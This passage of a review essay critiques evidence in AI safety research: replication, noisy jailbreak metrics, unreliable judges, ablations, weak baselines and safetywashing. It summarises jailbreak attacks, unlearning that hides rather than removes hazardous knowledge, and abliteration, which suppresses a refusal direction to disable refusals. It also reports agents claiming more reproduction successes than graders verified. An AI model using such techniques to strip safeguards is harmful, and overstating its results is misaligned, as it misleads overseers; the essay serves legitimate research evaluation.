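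Some of this work is lasting progress by the definition used here. Two teams, Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger, used different base models and tests at about the same time, and both found that RMU hides most of what it appears to remove. Their results show that a near-chance score on WMDP does not prove the knowledge is gone. Feng and colleagues question steps in certain attacks, which narrows what those attacks can show. Their criticism does not overturn this conclusion, because Deeb and Roger's controls and the quantization results don't depend on those steps. Later researchers also use the tests. *OpenUnlearning* includes relearning and quantization in its shared software, and Fan and colleagues use an optimized-prefix attack of the kind that Łucki and colleagues adapted to unlearning.

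The case is weaker for any single new benchmark. Qian and colleagues compare their benchmark with seven earlier ones in a table where only theirs has a full mark in every column, just as researchers proposing a new method compare it with older ones. Benchmarks can churn too, if each one adds a harder kind of question and the next replaces it before anyone has used it to choose or improve a method. The logical structures in Qian and colleagues' questions will matter more if other groups find the same weak points, or if a developer uses them to build a method that still works on questions outside the benchmark.

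## Would the reported gain appear again if the study were repeated?

Qi and colleagues reran RepNoise and matched the published numbers under the original setup, but not reliably under a slightly changed one. Whether a result replicates therefore depends on which parts of the setup the repetition keeps the same.

### Three ways to repeat a study

| What the researcher does | What a matching result shows | What could explain a different result |
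| --- | --- | --- |
| Reruns the authors' code on the same model and data | The published numbers came from this code, though a bug or a lucky random seed may come back with them | Missing files, newer software, random variation or a misreported number |
| Rebuilds the method from the paper | The description is complete enough, and the gain doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code | A detail the paper left out, a mistake in the rebuilding, or original code that differs from the description |
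| Repeats the test with new models or data | The gain extends beyond the original conditions | A real gain that holds only under the original conditions, or one that was never there |

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a call for papers from a leading machine learning conference, makes a similar distinction. It groups reproductions and replications as tests of specific published claims, and lists studies of new settings, datasets or model designs separately.

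When repeating a test of a defense, it matters most to try new models and data, because users and attackers won't keep to the original ones. Researchers often assume their results will carry over without testing whether they do. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of 72 papers on the security of language models, found that 34 at least partly extended findings from particular models to others without enough evidence.

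### Noise at each stage of a safety test

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines a typical safety test, from the list of prompts to the final score, for anything besides the method under test that could change the result.

Most lists of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only part of a list, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If an attack succeeds against a defense on 75 of 150 prompts, the standard error of that 50% success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 58%. A competing defense with a 45% attack success rate on a list of the same size might be no better. The interval also assumes that real requests resemble the ones on the list.

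The attack's settings add more variation. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in five configurations, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The configurations differed in details such as the conversation format and the rounding of the model's weights, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. In a separate test on Llama-2, a small formatting mistake in the attack code cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. A mistake like that makes a defense look stronger, and the program still runs without showing an error message.

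These case studies used only 100 prompts each, so they are noisy too. Five runs with the same true rate and independent errors would typically differ by about 10 points from lowest to highest. All five configurations used the same prompts, which should make chance differences smaller. The settings therefore probably matter, but the experiment can't show how much each one contributes.

Results also vary with how the model generates its answers. In most tests, it always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a model that refuses in the test may sometimes comply in use. If it complies 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated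 Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 on a broad test with few samples per prompt, even though some of their failures were random and easy to miss with so few samples.

The noise matters when one method beats another by five or ten points, but it does not cast doubt on very large effects. In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, the attack success rate against RPO rose from 0% to 98%, and no plausible choice of prompts explains that. Beyer and colleagues accept that small datasets need fewer resources and can be enough when the effect is large.

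### What judges get wrong

The last stage is the judge. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models and had two popular judges score more than five million answers. The gap between the judges' success rates reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Because the gap varied from case to case, switching judges could change the rankings as well as the rates. Nobody labeled the answers by hand, so the comparison shows only that at least one judge was often wrong.

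A smaller case does include human labels. In 2024, Guan and others compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. A gap that large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated the safety of both models, Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5. Testing more prompts would not have averaged out this bias. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall conclusion sound because it also relied on larger internal tests.

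Some judges only look for a refusal, so they count an answer as harmful even when the model agrees and then gives vague or wrong instructions. The StrongREJECT benchmark paper calls these cases "empty jailbreaks". An attack that makes the model incompetent can therefore look successful, and a defense that leaves the attacker with an incompetent model gets no credit. The StrongREJECT judge defines success more strictly, and it gave consistently lower rates than the other judge in Beyer and colleagues' comparison.

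Counting suspicious words can produce the opposite mistake. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm score that adds ten points for each listed word in an answer. A polite refusal containing "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. An attack that replaces refusals with real help can therefore lower the score.

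A judge can also make a defense look better than it is when the two are similar. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful answers in 100 attempts and the judge detects 30 of them. A filter built on the same model as the judge blocks those 30. The other ten reach the user, but the judge misses them again, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 10%. Deep and colleagues' output filter had this advantage. Judges can also make a defense look worse than it is. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that judges wrongly mark answers as harmful more often when the model uses Circuit Breakers.

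Attacks that get many tries also benefit from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking perhaps 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense.

### Models that change between tests

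A company can update the model behind a product name without telling anyone, put a new filter in front of it, or retire it. Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded 60% of the time on a closed model, but in a later test it succeeds only 10% of the time. The original result may have been wrong, or the company may have fixed the weakness, and nobody can find out which if the old version is gone.

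*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) shows how much older model versions can help with replication. AI agents tried to reproduce reported incidents in which AI systems had caused harm. Five models initially reproduced 57 of 108 incidents. Agents then investigated the other 51, trying older and weaker models if a model had avoided the harm and repairing the replication if it was at fault. This brought the total to 96, or 89%. Some of the reports therefore described real mistakes that current models no longer make. The procedure leans toward confirmation because the agents kept working only on the failed replications.

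Researchers who test closed models can record the exact model version and test date, publish the model's answers, and run the same test on an open-weight model. Others can then score the published answers with a different judge, but they can't use them to test a different attack, because that would require new answers from the model.

### Five refusals against two

Akram and colleagues combined two defenses against harmful fine-tuning, Vaccine and Booster, and compared the combination with each defense alone. They trained each defended Llama-2-7B model on 500 harmful examples and then asked it ten harmful questions. The model with Booster alone refused five, and the one with both defenses refused two. The 30-percentage-point gap between them comes from a difference of three questions.

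Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. There were seven refusals among the 20 answers. If the choice of defense made no difference, the seven refusals would be spread at random over the two groups of ten. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in Booster's group is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) · C(10, 7 − *k*) / C(20, 7)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The denominator is 77,520. Splits of 5–2, 6–1 and 7–0 in Booster's favor can occur in 11,340 + 2,100 + 120 = 13,560 ways, or 17.5% of the total. Equally large gaps in the other direction double this to 35%, so p is about 0.35. Two equally good defenses would differ by this much or more in about one such experiment in three. The result doesn't show that the defenses are equal either, since the 95% interval for Booster's 50% runs from 24% to 76%.

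Akram and colleagues make this calculation themselves and call the difference an observed pattern, not an established effect. In a second run of the combined defense with identical settings, the model refused four questions instead of two, leaving a gap of one answer. The researchers estimate that separating 50% from 20% would take about 40 prompts per defense, and separating 50% from 40% would take several hundred. More prompts would not show how much the results vary when the model is retrained, which would require several training runs to measure. The abstract still offers practical guidance on choosing between the methods, though this evidence can hardly support it.

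### The best of twenty equal defenses

A crowded field makes small samples more misleading because attention goes to whichever method ranks first. Imagine twenty defenses that are equally good, each with a true attack success rate of 30%. Their developers test each on 100 prompts. The standard deviation of each measured rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest of twenty results lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true rate:

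0.30 − 1.87 × 0.046 ≈ 0.21

The apparent winner therefore has an attack success rate of about 21% (an exact calculation with whole numbers of prompts gives just under 22%). It seems to cut successful attacks by almost a third from the true rate, although it is no better than the other nineteen. This apparent gain shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

| Prompts per defense | Standard deviation | Average score of the apparent winner |
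| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 21% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 27% |
| 7,300 | 0.5 points | 29% |

Few researchers could run 7,300 prompts on every defense, and the usual prompt lists are much shorter. Choosing the winner on one set of prompts and testing it again on another takes fewer prompts. The selection doesn't bias the second result, so on average it returns to 30%. With 1,000 new prompts, it would fall between about 27% and 33% 95% of the time.

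Real benchmarks differ from this example in two ways. All the defenses usually face the same prompts, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts their scores together, and the differences between them vary less than the calculation assumes. But a developer may try many settings on the benchmark and publish only the best, so far more than twenty versions may be competing.

### Who repeats safety studies?

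*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* argues that safety claims should stay provisional until other teams have tried to break them, and notes that independent replications are uncommon in AI generally. However, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) has invited people to repeat published work since 2018. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS and accepted 16 papers. Two of them repeat the same interpretability study and two retest the same fairness method, so some results get more than one independent check. Judging by their titles, none retests a jailbreak defense, a defense against harmful fine-tuning or an unlearning method. The closest examines a way to protect personal photographs from malicious editing.

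Much of the independent repetition in these three fields has come from teams looking for weaknesses, such as Qi and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues. Their work is valuable, but it doesn't show how often results in these fields replicate, because the teams chose which defenses to test and often changed the attack as well.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes choosing papers to replicate partly by whether other critical research depends on them and whether they seem unlikely to replicate. These are good reasons to check a paper, but the share of failures among papers chosen this way would overstate how often AI safety papers fail to replicate. The informal evidence is even harder to interpret. A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as zroe1 reported trouble replicating several well-received safety papers, and suggested that a junior researcher could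 check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours.

The largest systematic replication in any of the three fields may be *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks, 22 with the help of official code and 8 from the paper alone. The agents took 28 minutes per attack on average. The researchers then ran each attack under conditions as close as possible to the original. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 points higher than the published rates.

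Errors in both directions partly cancel out in that average. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The procedure also pushed the average up. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points too low, an agent tried again to repair it, and the researchers kept the new version only if it did at least as well. They had no similar step for results that were too high. The study is good evidence that many published attacks work roughly as described, but the near-zero average makes the match look closer than it was.

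### What AI agents can repeat, and at what cost

Agents do less well on machine learning papers in general. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one result from each for agents to reproduce. Each of four agents tried every paper once, and a separate language model graded the attempts from the agents' logs and output files.

The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the authors had released code, data and trained weights. Without the weights, the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, but most failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. The more common causes of failure were rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers and running the wrong experiment. Lack of computing power was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used only 29%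 of their budget on average.

These rates probably understate what agents could do by late 2026, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. The benchmark also excludes papers that need a paid model API, which rules out much of the research on jailbreaking commercial chatbots. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though the papers and standards differed.

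An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. The four agents claimed 128 successes, while the grader found 73. The weakest agent claimed 43 and the grader found 10, but the strongest claimed 19 and the grader found 27. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the allowed range. No humans had repeated the studies, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper caused the mismatch.

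A public contest in the summer of 2026 had the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), volunteers used coding agents to check papers from another major conference, and an automated judge reviewed their records. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

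Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the supposed falsifications, so that 23% should not be read as the share of wrong papers. But the contest did find real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, and some authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. A failed attempt by an agent is a reason to look at a paper more closely, but people still have to decide what went wrong.

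Agents can also check a paper without repeating its experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent check 100 papers against any code released with them. Of the 87 papers with released code, only 8 had code the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, many of them missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the code. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Such an audit can reveal that a defense's code doesn't match its description, but someone still has to run the defense to learn whether the gain appears again.

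## Which part of a method produces the gain, and would a simple baseline match it?

A successful replication shows that a method's higher score is repeatable, but it doesn't show which part of the method raised the score. Many defenses combine a new idea with ordinary changes, such as more refusal examples, longer training or better settings. If the ordinary changes produce the gain, later researchers who adopt the new idea get nothing from it. Researchers can detect this problem by running ablations and comparing the method with well-tuned baselines.

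### What an ablation can and cannot show

Most ablations remove one part at a time. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes the procedure for image classifiers. Researchers train a model with every technique, drop one (such as random cropping or adversarial training), retrain, and compare how well the two models resist attack. This works when the parts act independently, but it can mislead badly when they interact.

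Suppose a jailbreak defense combines a new loss term with extra refusal examples, and its developers measure all four combinations. The numbers are invented.

| New loss term | Extra refusal examples | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 22% |
| No | Yes | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |

The loss term and the examples together cut the attack success rate by 40 points. Removing the loss term from the full defense raises the rate by only one point, and removing the examples raises it by only two, because either part alone achieves nearly the full reduction. Someone who saw only the two removal results would wrongly conclude that neither part has much effect. The loss term works, but it adds little for a developer who already has the examples.

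The interaction is the gain from both parts together minus the gain from each part alone:

(60 − 20) − (60 − 22) − (60 − 21) = 40 − 38 − 39 = −37 points

A negative number means that the parts overlap, and a positive number means that they depend on each other. If the loss term alone gave 59% and the examples alone gave 58%, the interaction would be 40 − 1 − 2 = +37 points. Removing either part would then undo almost the entire gain. If each part were credited with the damage caused by its removal, the credits would add up to 77 points for a 40-point improvement.

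Testing every combination of parts soon takes a lot of compute, since a method with five parts has 32 versions. A compromise is to test the plain model, each part alone, the full method, and the full method with each part removed in turn, which takes 12 versions. The researchers should also retune the remaining parts after each removal and give every version the same compute. If a new loss term doubles the training time, the version without it should train for as long as the version with it.

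An ablation's results apply only to the attacks it includes. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared models trained with different versions of a safer pretraining recipe, before and after an attack that suppresses refusals. Rephrasing the training data gave the most refusals of harmful prompts before the attack, but the attack largely undid the benefit. Versions that also added refusals or labels to the data held up much better. Without testing the attack, researchers would have credited the wrong ingredient. Each model was tested on only 50 harmful prompts, though, so small differences between the recipes are unreliable.

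*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) shows how hard an ablation can be to interpret. Its defense, CRL, extends Circuit Breakers, and the ablation compared four versions. The version without two of the loss terms did about as well as Circuit Breakers. Restoring one term helped consistently. Restoring the other made little difference overall, helping against attacks on the model's input but not against attacks on its internal representations. The best version had both terms and harder training examples. The paper calls the second term important, but no version combined the harder examples with the first term alone, so the second may contribute little even in the best version. When Hossain and colleagues attacked the released CRL model by malicious fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.85, the same as with no defense. The ablation could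 not have revealed this because it tested other kinds of attack.

Interactions also matter when developers install several defenses at once. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination, against 19 attacks. They found no single best defense, but some combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. A defense that does little on its own may therefore be worth keeping, and a strong one may be redundant alongside others. Each attack used a single message, so the best combination could differ for longer conversations.

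### Tuning only the new method

Researchers know their own method well and have much more incentive to keep adjusting it until it works than to do the same for the older methods they hope to beat.

Suppose two equally good methods have scores that vary with their settings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A team tries 40 settings for its own method and reports the best score, but runs the older method at a single arbitrary setting. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 40 is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method appears to win by about 11 points. This lead would persist on new prompts because the chosen settings really are better, whereas a lead from picking the luckiest of many noisy results would disappear. The new method would lose its lead only if someone tuned the older method too.

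Comparisons of unlearning methods are especially vulnerable to poorly tuned baselines. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that all of its baselines were highly sensitive to the learning rate. With a poor choice they either removed very little or ruined the model, so the researchers tuned the rate for each method. By contrast, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) runs GradDiff, DPO, NPO and RMU at the default settings of a shared software package, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses one learning rate for most of its eleven methods. Identical settings favor whichever method they happen to suit, even though they look fair.

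Default settings are risky partly because settings that work well on one benchmark don't always work well on another. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) cites a finding that some methods need much smaller learning rates on one benchmark than on a question-and-answer dataset. It therefore tunes again on the second benchmark and gives each method the same number of trials, as *OpenUnlearning* did with 27 trials per method. Equal trials are a good but imperfect rule, because a method with six settings to tune needs a longer search than a method with one.

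Tuning a defense can change its measured side effects as well as its measured protection. When Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, the defenses did less damage to general knowledge in five of six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss fell from 14 points to 8. A rival who tested Booster at its default settings would have made it look more harmful to the model than it needs to be.

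### Audits of three other fields

Researchers in other parts of computer science have checked whether reported gains accumulated over the years. The earliest of the three audits discussed here covered information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents for a query. The field's researchers share test collections from a yearly competition called TREC, each with documents, queries and human judgments of relevance. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) examined whether scores on these collections had risen since 1998.

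For a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues went through every paper at one leading conference from 1998 to 2008 and at another from 2004 to 2008, and found 108 with relevant results. For each, they recorded the scores of the baseline and the improved system. If the gains had accumulated, both scores would have risen over time, but they showed no upward trend on the main search task. On one collection, a free search program beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The 108 papers used 83 different collections or variants, which made the lack of progress hard to notice. Scores did rise steadily on one web search task, so the method could detect progress.

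The audit prompted workshops on reproducibility and more careful study of baselines. However, *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that the audit's graphs mixed tests using short queries with tests using long descriptions. On every collection, some published results beat the best competition score for short queries alone, and on two collections most did. The paper also cites a 2014 study in which carefully tuned methods beat the best existing systems. The claim that search had stopped improving was therefore too strong, but the finding about weak baselines held.

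Kharazmi and colleagues then tested whether weak baselines matter. They applied six techniques for making search results more varied to 71 existing systems of different quality. A significant gain on a weak system was a poor guide to whether the same technique would help a strong one, and the technique sometimes made the strong one worse. Testing on several weak systems did not solve the problem. The invented defense above shows the same overlap, because its loss term adds 38 points to a plain model but only one point to a model that already has the refusal examples.

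Neural networks seemed to be making rapid progress by 2018 in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers on neural methods from four conferences and asked the papers' authors for any missing code or data. They could reproduce seven, which they ran with the settings reported as best in the original papers. They tried 35 settings for each simple baseline. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

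On one dataset, showing every user the same list of the most popular items put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The neural method's original paper had not included that baseline. The audit suggests this could happen in a busy field because authors compared new neural methods mainly with other neural methods, so one weak comparison became the starting point for the next.

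*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, similarly found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The first audit also cites an analysis in which two recent neural search methods did not significantly beat carefully tuned older ones. The problem had therefore returned to information retrieval ten years after that field's audit, this time with neural methods.

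The third audit is the best model for an experiment. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, and papers in the field often claimed to more than double the accuracy of old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three datasets. They used the same network for every method, tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds on data separate from the test set, and trained the best version of each ten times.

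Accuracy stayed roughly flat from 2006 to 2019. On pictures of birds, contrastive loss, the oldest method, ranked a matching picture nearest 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than any newer method. On the other two datasets, the best newer methods beat contrastive loss by three to four percentage points. Those gains are real but far smaller than the published ones.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper that ran two old methods with only a fraction of the available training pairs and, in one case, a badly chosen setting. Later authors copied those low scores into their own tables. Another widely cited paper ran its new method on a stronger network than the competing methods used. That network scored 49% on the birds before any metric learning, compared with 41% for the weaker one. Most papers had also used the test set to pick their best model.

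These fields measure average performance when nobody is trying to make the system fail, so their audits aren't direct evidence of how well defenses hold up under attack. But weak baselines spread in the same ways whether or not there is an attacker.

### Simple methods in the safety fields

The simplest jailbreak is to ask plainly for the harmful answer and ask again after a refusal. Luo and Han used this as their baseline and gave it as many attempts as the attacks in each group. They counted a harmful request as successful if any attempt worked. If an attack had several variants, they divided its attempts among them.

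With five attempts at each of 100 requests against GPT-4o, plain asking succeeded on 7%, while three well-known attacks that assign the model a persona never succeeded. With 80 attempts against Vicuna, an older open-weight model, plain asking succeeded on 98%, while four attacks in which a language model rewrites the request succeeded on only 70% to 91%. Against GPT-4o, the same four attacks succeeded on 34% to 87%, compared with 11% for plain asking. These attacks can therefore help, but researchers who tested one only on Vicuna and gave the plain request a single attempt could easily mistake the benefit of extra attempts for the benefit of the method.

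For companies that fine-tune models on customers' harmless data, the natural baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per update) and number of steps. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) also suggests lowering the learning rate as a simple and effective measure. Yet *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that studies of how fine-tuning weakens safety have generally not explored learning rates and optimizers.

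A new defense that cuts unsafe answers from 16% to 5% may do no more than a better learning rate would. The comparison has to include accuracy on the customer's task, because a model that barely learns from fine-tuning will also keep its safety training. None of this helps with open-weight models.

*AsFT* (2025) compares a defense of the same name with two older defenses that rely on added data. The older defenses did well within a narrow range of learning rates, but harmful answers rose quickly outside it. AsFT worked over a wider range, so how far it beats the older defenses depends on the learning rate used for the comparison. The wider range is convenient, but a company that controls the training could also find the right rate for an older defense and keep to it.

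The unlearning method RMU is named for misdirection, which it attempts by training activations toward a random vector scaled by a constant *c*. At *c* = 0 the vector disappears, and training simply shrinks the activations toward zero. In an ablation, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tried seven values of *c* from 0 to 10. On Llama-2-7B, with the smallest forget set, unlearning at *c* = 0 lowered Extraction Strength from 0.80 to 0.51. The other six values lowered it to between 0.41 and 0.51, with no steady trend, and scores on the retain set hardly differed.

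Disturbing the activations without any random direction produced about three quarters of the best reduction. The remaining quarter could come from the vector or from chance. On the smaller model Phi-1.5, the same score stayed at its pre-unlearning value of 0.60 whatever the value of *c*. Because the method had no effect on that model, the ablation there can't show which part of the method works.

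Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on several additions meant to make unlearned models resist attack, tuning learning rates and other main settings within fixed ranges. RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial training on the model's activations, was not consistently more robust than plain RMU. Its written answers contained the correct hazardous fact slightly more often than plain RMU's (21% compared with 16%). Two additions to NPO did make it more robust. Adding TAR to RMU also improved robustness, but it markedly reduced the model's ability to follow instructions and solve problems. New methods of this kind should still have to beat plain RMU as a baseline.

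### Does a safety score only follow general capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply the idea of a baseline to whole benchmarks. Their baseline is simply a more capable model. If models score higher on a safety benchmark whenever they get larger or train for longer, a higher score is poor evidence that safety research has achieved anything. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. The test has four steps:

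1. Collect the scores of *m* models on a set of capability benchmarks. The main analysis uses 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Rescale each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, which gives a table *B* with a row for each model.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)_*i*. For the chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation.
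4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and compute Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*_i² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *d*_i is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks.

ρ is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues orient every safety score so that higher means safer, and they treat any ρ below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average.

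| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising models on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
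| WMDP, three subjects | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81% to −88% |

About half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The choice of formula can determine the result. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because its formula includes accuracy. Another measure of the same property, which leaves accuracy out of its formula, had a correlation of 20%.

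The jailbreak benchmarks pass this test, since more capable models were no safer on them and perhaps slightly less safe. But with only 26 models, a measured correlation of −31% between capability and safety is compatible with anything from about −60% to slightly above zero, and models from the same family are not independent. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a fixed list of outdated jailbreaks could pass and still be a poor measure of how well models resist new ones.

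WMDP passes too, but its strong negative correlation with general capability creates the opposite problem. A model that knows less in general also knows less about weapons, so a method can improve its WMDP score just by damaging the model. A fair baseline for unlearning would be an ordinary model that is equally capable at everything else.

The test also has a weakness, because a correlation across models doesn't reveal its cause. Companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, so their safety scores could rise with capability because of separate safety work. Comparing a defended model with the same model undefended avoids this problem. Ren and colleagues answer that researchers have often dropped such rules once a benchmark became popular. The metric learning paper with the stronger network is an example of the result.

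Their correlations also describe models released by 2024, and they recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. The newer results from Luo and Han cover only six models, too few for a useful correlation, but they don't show a simple link. After 80 plain attempts, Llama 2 had complied with 9% of harmful requests, the more capable Llama 3 with 27%, and Claude Sonnet 4, released much later than either, with 9%.

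## Does knowing why a method works predict when it will fail?

Mechanistic understanding here means an account of what a method changes inside the model, and it must yield predictions that a benchmark score does not. An ablation can show that a new loss term produces a defense's gain without showing what the term does to the model. Models treated with RMU score near chance on WMDP, but the score doesn't show whether the tested facts are gone. A useful account of RMU would predict whether those facts can come back.

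Three tests help to tell such an account from a plausible story:

- Researchers can use it to name a failure before they have seen it.
- It guides a repair, and the repair works.
- It carries over to models other than those it came from.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One reason for these requirements is that an explanation can create an illusion of understanding if researchers test it only on the kind of data that produced it, as *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns. An interpretation should also beat a baseline. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, credits a method only if looking inside a model gives better predictions of its behavior than a tester could make from its outputs.

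### Refusal and a single direction

A layer's activations form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average activations on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction. They found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, the models refused harmful requests far less often. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

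This account implied that anyone able to edit a model's weights should be able to switch off refusal without any harmful training examples and with little damage to the model. No refusal benchmark would reveal that weakness. Arditi and colleagues confirmed this prediction. In the largest model of each family, scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 1.5 points of the original, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

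The account has also guided repairs, which train a model to keep refusing when the direction is gone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) uses longer refusals to spread the signal over more of the answer, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) switches the direction off at random during training. Reviewing earlier work in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) reports that longer refusals limited the drop in refusal to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models, and that random switching cut attack success by about 95%. These results mostly concern the attack that the account predicts. Young points out that defenses built around finding the direction may be less useful against edits that don't rely on one.

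The claim that a simple edit can control refusal has held up better than the claim that refusal has a single location, though even the first doesn't hold equally for every new model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions clearly differed, so refusal does not consist of one direction. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. Suppressing the safety direction left in place 30–50% of the refusals that were unrelated to safety. *Minionese* (2026) reviews other corrections, including that whole families of directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Young compared older and newer releases in five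 pairs of models. After direction-based edits, the newer release kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

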